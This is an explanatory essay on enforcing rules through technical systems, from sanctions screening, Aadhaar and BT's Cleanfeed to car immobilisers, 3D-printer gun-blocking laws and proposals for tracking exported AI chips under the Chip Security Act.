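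Screening customers works much better than screening each payment, because a bank knows its own customer's date of birth and has usually seen her passport, while a payment message may contain little more than a name. If she shares a name with a sanctioned person, staff can settle the question once instead of facing the same alert every time she pays. The approach depends on the other bank having checked its own customer properly. Banks must still meet other duties, such as those against money laundering, and the approach doesn't cover sanctions imposed by other countries.

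The regulation lets authorities penalise banks and their senior managers for failing to check customers, so the penalties are still mostly for missing sanctioned people. But payment companies must also report each year what share of payments they reject because of these sanctions, according to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator. A regulator could use those figures to find a bank that rejects far more payments than similar banks. Without them, refused customers are as hard to count as uploaders who never dispute a copyright claim.

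### What makes a new use "function creep"?

A system that can check everyone's identity or stop anyone's payment is useful for much more than rations and sanctions. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is supposed to do. This is narrower than the common usage, which often covers any new use. The system ends up doing a different kind of job, although each step looked like a small extension of the old one. According to Koops, this differs from innovation because the people making the change haven't properly acknowledged that it needs discussion.

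Such changes are likely because extending a screening system takes far less money and work than building one. To screen payments, a bank must connect its software to every payment, hire people to review alerts and keep records for regulators. Adding another name then takes seconds. The software works equally well on a list of terrorists, tax debtors or people who have criticised the president. Only a law, a contract or a promise keeps the last group off the list, and any of these can change without a change to the software.

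An AI Now Institute essay goes further than Koops and argues that repurposing is normal for algorithmic systems and shouldn't be treated as an exception. This argument has some merit, since few databases can be used for only one purpose. But ease of reuse doesn't determine which new uses appear. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen contrast the view that surveillance technology spreads by its own logic with the view that it spreads because its users are creative. Somebody has to want the new use and either get permission or find that none is needed.

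### Aadhaar: from voluntary number to general requirement

India's government launched Aadhaar in 2009 as a voluntary form of identification, which was especially useful to people without other papers. Departments then began to require it. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar card, but the requirements kept spreading. By 2017 the government required it for subsidised grain and tax returns, and had told banks and phone companies to link it to every account and SIM card.

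The system's technical task barely changed, since a phone company, like a ration dealer, needs to know whether a fingerprint matches an identity number. But its role in people's lives changed a great deal, because a tool for claiming benefits had become something an adult could hardly avoid. This is close to what Koops describes.

In September 2018, four of five judges on India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax. The court struck down the requirements to link Aadhaar to bank accounts and phone numbers, and stopped private companies from demanding authentication under contracts with their customers. These limits came from outside the system and left the database, the scanners and the connections between them in place, so a later government could reverse much of the ruling's effect without building anything.

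In 2019, Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again for customers who chose it. In January 2025, the government issued rules letting other private companies apply to use it for purposes that include promoting "ease of living". It gave travel, hospitality and online shopping as examples. A ministry and the Aadhaar authority must consider each application, and the law requires companies to offer another means of identification.

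The 2025 rules are harder to call function creep, since the government published a draft for comment in 2023. But the phrase "ease of living" could cover almost any business, so the real decisions will be individual approvals, which attract much less attention than a change in the law. The right to refuse may also weaken in practice if a hotel checks in Aadhaar users in a minute and makes everyone else queue.

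### BT: from child abuse images to films

In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a filter to block web pages with images of child sexual abuse. A charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, supplied the list of pages. Cleanfeed first picked out traffic to any server that hosted a listed page, then checked only that traffic for requests for the page itself. This let BT block one page without blocking every other site on the same server.

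In 2011 a group of film studios asked the High Court in London to make BT use the technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. The judge agreed, using a copyright provision that allowed orders against internet providers who knew their customers were infringing. Because BT already had the equipment, it estimated the cost at about £5,000 to start and £100 for each later update, which made it difficult to argue that the order was an unreasonable burden.

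The filter's existence helped the studios justify extending its use, even though BT had built it for something else and opposed the change. Other orders followed, and in 2014 the same judge extended blocking to websites that sold counterfeit luxury goods, although Parliament had passed no specific provision for trade marks.

The change was still easy to notice. BT could argue against it in open court, the judge published his reasons, and later defendants could appeal. One appeal reached the UK Supreme Court, which decided in 2018 that trade mark owners had to pay providers' costs of carrying out the orders. That made each extension a little more expensive for the people who wanted it, which was sensible because low costs had caused the problem.

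The difference between child abuse images and pirated films received less attention. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to view child abuse images, so a crude block does little harm. Blocking a site full of pirated films may also block lawful material, and the people who want that material weren't in court. The block on Newzbin2 was also hard to enforce, because the site soon offered its members software to get round it.

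### Card networks: from illegal purchases to lawful games

Two game stores restricted adult games without the involvement of a court or a new law. In July 2025 Valve, the company that runs Steam, removed a number of adult games and introduced a rule against content that might violate the standards of payment processors, card networks or banks. Days later itch.io, a store popular with small developers, hid all of its adult games from search while it reviewed them. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had been urging payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest.

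Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required restrictions, and said that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that it had tried to talk to Mastercard directly, and that payment processors had rejected its policy of selling lawful games, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts could be true, because a card network can write a broad rule and leave banks and processors to guess how it applies, and each has reason to guess cautiously.

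The same incentive leads banks to drop charities. Losing card payments could destroy a store, while losing a few games costs it very little, so itch.io hid everything first and reviewed individual games afterward. Developers of lawful games had nobody to appeal to. Their contract was with the store, which dealt with a processor, which dealt with a bank, which dealt with Mastercard, and each company could say the next one was responsible.

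This case fits Koops's definition best of the three. Card networks need some power over merchants, because otherwise criminals could use the networks to sell illegal goods. Here that power affected which lawful stories people could buy, without anyone announcing a change or accepting responsibility for it. It isn't a pure example of an embedded rule, since people at the stores chose what to remove, but they did so because they depended on a payment system that somebody else could switch off.

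### When a new use is worth having

Payment companies have also used this power for good. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments to Pornhub after a newspaper reported that the site hosted videos of child abuse, and the site removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. Many people would prefer that to waiting years for legislation. But that complaint concerned illegal material, and Pornhub knew which companies had acted and why.

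Aadhaar has useful extensions too. A worker from Jharkhand can now collect rations in Delhi, because shops across India can check the same fingerprint and subtract the grain from the same household's allowance. Under the old system, migrants often had to give up their rations when they moved. The government announced this expansion as a policy in its own right.

The EU's payment regulation contains an even clearer case. It requires banks to compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, to catch fraud and mistyped account numbers. This is also name matching, but the legislature gave it a separate purpose and separate rules. If the names almost match, the bank shows the customer the account holder's real name and she decides whether to pay. If the bank fails to do the check properly and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, it has to refund her. A false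 alert therefore makes her pause but doesn't block her payment, and the bank has a reason to avoid mistakes.

These extensions differ from creep because somebody with the authority to decide named the new purpose in advance and can answer for the results. They are therefore easier to challenge, but they can still be inaccurate. Jharkhand adopted its fingerprint check openly, and people still went without food. A new use needs a fresh review of the errors as well as the purpose. If a scanner rejects one customer in ten, those customers can show a passport at a phone shop, but they go without rice at a ration shop that has no working fallback.

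## Which rules can a machine enforce well?

Since October 1998, carmakers have had to fit every new car sold in the European Union with an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. The device costs about €50, and Dutch records show that it prevented a large share of car thefts. It is one of a few cases where building a rule into a technical system seems to work well, and these cases have enough in common to suggest which other rules a machine could enforce.

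### How immobilisers reduced car theft

Many thieves used to hot-wire cars, starting them by connecting the ignition wires by hand. An immobiliser blocks the car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so hot-wiring no longer works.

*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) treated the EU's deadline as a natural experiment, because a simple comparison of old and new cars would mix the immobiliser's effect with those of a car's age and newer cars' other security features. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, mainly because of the law rather than demand from owners of cars that attract thieves. The study used records of cars stolen in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, covering 24 models such as the Volkswagen Golf and Renault Clio. Manufacturers made the device standard on different models in different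 years, which helped to separate its effect from those of a car's age and year of manufacture.

The table sets the theft rate for cars without an immobiliser, before it became standard on their model, at 100.

| Cars | Theft rate |
|---|---|
| Without an immobiliser, before it became standard on that model | 100 |
| With an immobiliser | 63 |
| Without an immobiliser, after it became standard on that model | 130 |

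The rise from 100 to 130 is displacement, with some thieves switching to older cars. The estimate is imprecise, and the rise could be due to chance. Displacement mattered less each year as owners scrapped their old cars.

Van Ours and Vollaard describe the same results as a 46% fall for cars with the device, a 26% rise for cars without it and a gap of 72% between them. Those figures are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, they are a 37% fall, a 30% rise and a 51% gap. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall reduction in theft at 40% after allowing for displacement. It calculates that preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars, at a total cost of €1,700. Estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society range from about €5,000 to €12,000, so the rule saved much more than it cost.

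The immobiliser protected cheap cars much better than expensive ones. For executive cars such as the BMW 5 Series, the estimated effect was so small that it could have been due to chance. This is probably because joyriders take whatever is easy to steal, while professionals who want a particular car put in more effort. Some thieves stole keys from homes and changing rooms, or took cars away on trucks. After about ten years, professionals also learned to reprogram a car's electronics to start it without the original key.

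An immobiliser can withstand this kind of circumvention better than a digital lock can, because a thief who defeats one immobiliser gets only one car. The car's owner also wants the immobiliser to work.

In the United States, too, *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that thefts of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched control group. But the country didn't require immobilisers, and Hyundai and Kia sold many cars there without them. According to HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses*, thefts of these cars rose from 2021, partly because social media videos showed people how to steal them.

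Hyundai and Kia began offering an anti-theft software update in February 2023. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports that thefts of whole vehicles were 64% lower among cars that had received it. Owners who got the update may also have parked more carefully, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

### A fingerprint check that helped

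Fingerprint checks worked much better in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh than in Jharkhand. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied smartcards for two welfare programmes: pensions, and a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. The state let them choose at random which sub-districts got the cards first, in an area of about 19 million people. They compared 112 early sub-districts with 45 that waited at least two years.

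Officials on the work scheme often claimed wages for people who had done no work, and kept the money. With a smartcard, the worker had to scan a finger before anyone could collect her wages. The state also moved payments from post offices, which were often far away, to bank agents in the villages, most of them local women.

| Outcome | Change in the early sub-districts |
|---|---|
| Time spent collecting each wage payment | 22 minutes less (20%) |
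| Wait between doing the work and getting paid | 5.8 to 10 days less (17–29%) |
| Share of wages lost to leakage | 12.7 percentage points less (41%) |
| Share of pensions lost to leakage | 2.8 percentage points less (47%) |

These averages cover everyone in the early sub-districts, although only about half of payments there used smartcards after two years. On the work scheme, the estimated fall in leakage was worth $38.5 million a year, and the new payment system cost about $4 million.

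People without cards could still get paid, with the agent checking their old documents and recording the payment by hand. They also received their money faster, but leakage fell only among households with cards. This comparison isn't experimental, and people with and without cards may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the village agents reduced the delays and the fingerprint check reduced the theft.

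Under this fallback, an official could still claim wages for an invented worker who had no card. The state accepted some fraud to avoid turning away real workers, but leakage fell by about two-fifths. Access to the scheme did not suffer, and the share of households that had worked on it rose by 7 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups did worse on average, though some individuals may have.

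Two other differences help explain why Jharkhand's check did so badly. The reader in Andhra Pradesh compared the finger with a print stored on the card, so it didn't need a connection to a central database. The fingerprint also showed that a worker was present, which is what officials there had been lying about, whereas dealers in Jharkhand could cheat customers who were present.

Andhra Pradesh nearly abandoned its smartcards in 2013 because local officials, many of whom had been losing money to the new system, kept passing on bad stories about the cards and hardly any good ones. The trial helped to save them, as did a survey in which 90% of the workers who had used or enrolled for a card preferred it. Complaints can therefore exaggerate a system's faults as well as hide them. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* warns that other states may struggle to copy the result, because Andhra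 Pradesh was unusually well run and put a lot of effort into the project.

### Banknotes and speed limits

Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes. Notes in many currencies carry a pattern of small rings that looks like decoration, and the copier checks for rings spaced at particular distances. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed the pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation. Image programs such as Photoshop use a different detector, which a group of central banks supplies to software companies without telling them exactly how it works.

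There is no estimate for banknote detection as good as the one for immobilisers, because nobody counts the forgeries that a copier prevents. The check makes casual forgery harder, though a determined forger can use an older program or a printing press. It bothers very few people, and an illustrator who needs a picture of a banknote can usually get one from the central bank.

The EU's speed assistance works differently, because drivers can overrule it. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 has a system that reads the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If the driver goes too fast, the system sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the accelerator or reduces the engine's power. The driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder, or switch it off until the next time the car is started.

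The override matters because the system makes many mistakes. To pass the official road test, it has to identify the correct speed limit over only about 90% of the distance. If it reads a 30 km/h sign on a side road while the car is on a motorway, a limiter that the driver could not overrule might slow the car dangerously, while a mistaken warning would only be annoying.

The drawback is that a driver who wants to speed can ignore the warning. It's too early to say how many crashes the EU's rule has prevented, so speed assistance shows how to work around an inaccurate sensor but isn't yet a proven success.

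### What these systems have in common

In all four cases, the machine checks a fact it can sense that is closely related to the legal question. Somebody who starts a car with its own key is nearly always allowed to drive it. MiDAS had no such fact to check, because failing to return a form is weak evidence that a person meant to commit fraud.

The set of things the machine looks for is also small and rarely changes. A car has a few valid keys, a smartcard holds one person's fingerprints, and central banks issue new notes only every few years. Speed limits change more often, which is one reason speed assistance makes mistakes.

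Machines are better at enforcing rules that have few lawful exceptions. Hardly anyone needs an exact copy of a banknote or has a good reason to start a stranger's car. Copyright has many more exceptions, and YouTube's Content ID can't recognise most of them.

Mistakes usually do little harm, and people can get the same thing done another way. A driver whose key fails can call a garage, and a worker whose card fails can get paid by hand.

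A system doesn't have to meet every condition equally well. Speed assistance needs an override because its sensor is unreliable, while an immobiliser doesn't because it rarely makes a mistake that matters. A system that is inaccurate and has no override is a poor way to enforce a rule, especially if its mistakes have serious consequences.

Two American states have just provided a way to test the conditions on a system that doesn't exist yet. This is a better test than looking back at a handful of successes, where common features are easy to find.

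### The laws on 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually by adding thin layers of plastic. People can print a gun, or important parts of one, without a background check or a serial number. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that American police recovered nearly 27,500 privately made guns in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, though the figures don't show how many came from printers.

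New York passed the first law requiring 3D printers to block gun-making jobs, as part of a budget bill signed on 27 May 2026. New York State Senate's *Section 396-EEEE Three-dimensional printers* (2026) forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, the printer must not start a job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law's definition of a 3D printer also includes machines that cut a shape out of solid material.

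A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write the rules. If the group decides the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind. The requirement will therefore begin in 2029 at the earliest.

California's law, which became final on 26 September 2026, depends on a standard that nobody has written. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations, so a standard published in June 2029 might not lead to rules until mid-2031. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban on selling ordinary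 printers will probably never take effect.

*California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that the law exempts existing machines. It also exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry. But the legislature removed an exemption for industrial printers in August, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The department may create further exceptions.

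### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

The proposed method is geometric matching, in which software measures an object's shape and dimensions, compares them with a library of known gun parts and rejects anything too similar. New York's law lets the state build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers. The state must keep the library secure, because people who want to print guns illegally could use the working designs in it.

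Supporters say the technology is ready. A representative of Physna, which develops geometric search, told ABC News that the technology is "mature" and already in use. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill, made a similar claim in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

Physna may well be right that its software is good at finding similar shapes, but an engineer searching a catalogue for a spare bracket is not looking for a part that someone has tried to disguise. A person printing a gun can alter the design until the software accepts it, testing each version on her own printer, and then share the one that works. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its head said "it's not going to work" and expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

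Stricter software would catch more altered gun designs but also block more harmless objects, because many other machines also contain tubes, pins and blocks with holes in them. Udinmwen (2026) raises the same concern in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*. Most people never print a gun, so most of the blocked print jobs could be lawful, as with upload filters that look for something rare.

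Blocking a lawful print can be more than a minor nuisance, because people use 3D printers to make prosthetic limbs and aircraft parts as well as toys. An earlier version of California's bill would have required standards for acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. The final version leaves performance standards to later guidance or regulations. New York's working group must consider how to prevent circumvention, but the law doesn't require it to provide an appeal when a printer blocks a lawful print.

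The privacy objection depends on where the check happens. If the printer sends every design to a company's server, the company can see an inventor's unfinished product or a patient's replacement hand. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, written for EFF, calls New York's requirement "surveillance and censorship". Checking designs on the printer would be more private, but the printer would need regular updates, and people could study its copy of the matching data to find out which designs the check misses.

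The check could also let manufacturers restrict printers for their own benefit. Under one option in the earlier California bill, a printer would accept jobs only from a single approved program, which could belong to the manufacturer. That would make guns harder to print, but it would also give the manufacturer a new way to control which software, and perhaps which materials, its customers use. Makers of paper printers have already tried to control which toner cartridges their customers use.

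### Why banknotes are easier

Banknote detection is an imperfect precedent for these laws. It also stops an ordinary machine from making an illegal object, but central banks design the notes and can add a pattern that copiers can detect. The number of note designs in circulation is limited, and the banks know about every new one before the public does. Anyone with design software, however, can create a new gun part and has no reason to mark it.

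The more important difference is that a forged banknote has to look like a real one, while a gun part only has to work. A forger who changes the design enough to get past the copier may end up with a note that no shop will accept, but someone making a gun part can often change its appearance without making the gun any less dangerous.

| Condition | Banknote detection | Gun-part detection |
|---|---|---|
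| Fact the machine can sense | A pattern added by the issuer | Similarity to a known part |
| Set of targets | Closed and slow to change | Open, with new designs at any time |
| Lawful exceptions | Very few | Props, licensed makers and harmless parts of similar shape |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually low | Ranges from a lost toy to a delayed medical device |
| Fallback for lawful users | Images from the central bank | None required so far |

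Displacement is also likely to be worse than it was with cars. A thief has to find and steal another older car each time, and old cars gradually disappear. One old printer can make many guns, and there are already millions of printers. EFF points out that people can also build printers from widely available equipment.

The best argument for the laws is that they can be useful without stopping experts. Immobilisers worked best against casual thieves, and some of the people printing guns seem to be casual too. Everytown's *Leading the Way* describes an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. A teenager who downloads a popular design and presses "print" might give up if the printer blocks it. The laws would help less if somebody posted an altered file that worked, because other teenagers could download it.

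A narrower rule would have a better chance of working. Printers could block only close copies of widely shared designs for complete gun parts. That would miss most new designs, but it would interfere with far fewer lawful prints, and a person could review the remaining mistakes quickly. Before adopting even this rule, New York's working group could test the software on thousands of ordinary machine parts and on gun parts that skilled designers had altered to evade it. A test using only unaltered gun files would show little about how well the law would work after its first month.

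## What would follow from building export rules into AI chips?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have still taken large numbers there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Congress may soon require a way of checking where exported chips are. Some researchers would go further and make chips that stop working without a valid licence. Both ideas can rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features in a chip or its firmware (the basic software stored on it) that report on or limit how the chip is used.

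### How the chips reach China

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that a controlled chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it, and any of them can divert it. He said American officials have few chances to intercept a shipment because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but factories elsewhere make them.

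Indictments and news reports have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. The chips in those schemes set a minimum for the total, but any higher estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling went undetected. If the known schemes involved 50,000 chips and investigators missed half of the smuggling, the true total would be 100,000. If they missed 90%, it would be 500,000. The figure of 450,000 has the same uncertainty.

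Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia maintains that it didn't knowingly sell to companies that diverted chips to China (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

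The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips and some inspections abroad to enforce export controls. Inspectors can be fooled. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who counted the machines and read the labels might have found nothing wrong.

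### From reporting a chip to disabling it

Proposals for controlling chips range from keeping better records to blocking particular computations.

| Mechanism | What it does | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sends the identity and status of each chip to its maker or a regulator | Somebody investigates |
| Location verification | Tests whether the chip could be where its owner says | Somebody investigates |
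| Expiring licence | Stops or slows the chip when its permission runs out | The owner loses the use of the chip |
| flexHEG | Blocks work that breaks whatever rules are currently loaded | The owner loses some or all of the work |

Nvidia already has software for the first two. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them.

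An expiring licence is a short message that identifies one chip and specifies how long that chip may run. The issuer signs the message with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the licence. James Petrie described a version called offline licensing in 2024, which works without a constant internet connection because the owner can load each licence by hand. The chip has to keep track of how much of its allowance it has used, even after a power cut. It also has to reject older firmware that lacks the licence check, or the owner could reinstall it.

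The most ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described in 2025. A second processor sits beside the AI chip, monitors its work and enforces a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules could, for example, limit how many chips work together on one computation unless the owner has a licence. Authorised people could later change the rules without replacing the hardware.

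A flexHEG processor could count chips or operations fairly easily. It would have difficulty enforcing a rule against "military use", because a navy and a shipping company might run the same calculation to plan a route. Its designers would have to replace the purpose with something measurable, as MiDAS did when it treated an unreturned form as proof of fraud.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

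Location verification can work by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took. The number has to be random because otherwise an accomplice near the server could store the right answer in advance.

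Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five of them travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer by speeding up the signal through the fibre.

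Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre. A cautious regulator would assume that speed, since a smuggler might build a radio or laser link for part of the route.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

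If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 km away, because even at the speed of light a signal would need about 30 milliseconds to get there and back. The chip also cannot be in Hainan, China's southern island province, because the nearest part of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, still too far for a 10-millisecond reply.

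The method works much less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, even assuming the signal travelled through fibre. That leaves very little time for network equipment and the chip's calculation, so a lawful chip in Hanoi could easily fail the test. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but the regulator may still need to send an inspector.

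### What the timing doesn't show

A chip can be where its owner promised and still do work for a company that could not lawfully buy it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott citing reports that Chinese developers have used advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 to address this. Checking compliance with the rule requires finding out who the customers are, which can't be done by verifying a chip's location.

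A missing reply is also hard to interpret. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. Some secure data centres deliberately have no outside connection.

If an exported chip doesn't reply, the chance that it was smuggled depends on how common smuggling is. Suppose a million exported chips are supposed to reply, none of the smuggled ones do, and 5% of the others also fail to.

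| Smuggled chips | Silent smuggled chips | Silent lawful chips | Share of silent chips that are smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |

Either result would be far better than banks get from their payment alerts, and would give investigators useful leads. But even in the better case, a system that automatically penalised every silent chip would penalise 45,000 lawful ones.

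### What tracking would cost

The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out the tracking bill now before Congress, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

The cost to industry is less clear. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that one new duty, supplying information that BIS asks for, would cost companies less than $214 million a year, but that figure is only the threshold above which a cost counts as large under American budget law. The estimate also leaves out the cost of tracking the bill's main target, chips that already need an export licence, because the law doesn't count licence conditions as new duties.

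Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timed replies with physical inspections. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. This is a strong result if the ranges they chose are realistic, but a wrong assumption shared by all the simulations would make them all wrong. Feldgoise still told Tavenner that timed replies had serious limitations and that inspections were a useful supplement.

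### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

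The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among inspections, attestations (formal statements from a trusted company that it can account for its chips), timed replies and other methods that work, so it doesn't require every chip to answer timed messages. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill of May 2025. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

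| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Companies must report chips that fail the check | Within 180 days | Rule due within 1 year | Rule due within 1 year, but the duty is optional |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
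| Stronger mechanisms after the review | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The change to the reporting duty could matter a lot. Under the March text, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the rule only "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could learn that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS.

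Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also rightly objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones. A company that knows when the inspector is coming can borrow servers for the day or build dummy ones.

The bill has come close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to include it along with two other export-control measures. On 3 December, Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

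According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and its final text was still to come, possibly within days. The wording on reporting and deadlines could therefore still differ from both the March and June versions. If the bill becomes law this month with the same deadlines, the first checks will be compulsory by December 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until about the end of 2030.

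### Can companies do it, and is it safe?

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

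Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it. The company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because it is unlikely to make customers use a tool that can't locate chips at all. But locating the chips of a cooperative cloud provider is easier than catching a smuggler who has the machine in a workshop, so the association's word "untested" is still fair for catching smugglers.

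CSET's researchers judged possible methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. A satellite receiver is a poor choice because the owner can feed it a false signal. The researchers recommend that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria, which would let companies develop better ones. The attestations in the bill deserve more suspicion because a company that loses chips may not want to search hard for them. Huizenga's amendment is meant to address this by requiring the company to keep secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

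The bill's supporters mainly argue from national security. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The original bill also suggests that better detection could let the government relax some controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries, which should appeal to exporters (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). For example, if BIS could check on a data centre in Malaysia, it would have less reason to refuse the sale.

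Critics worry that attackers could exploit any feature the government makes companies add to chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill as introduced also told officials to assess features that would check what a chip was computing, slow the chip down or shut it off. Nvidia has made a similar argument. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected kill switches and back doors (hidden ways into a system), days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected security risks in one of its chips.

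This objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against timed replies. An attacker who takes over a kill switch can stop all the chips, whereas one who takes over a system for timing replies can learn where chips are and make some look lost, but the chips keep running. Huizenga's June amendment partly addresses the concern by stating that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that limits a chip to certain places) or any physical change to the hardware for location checks.

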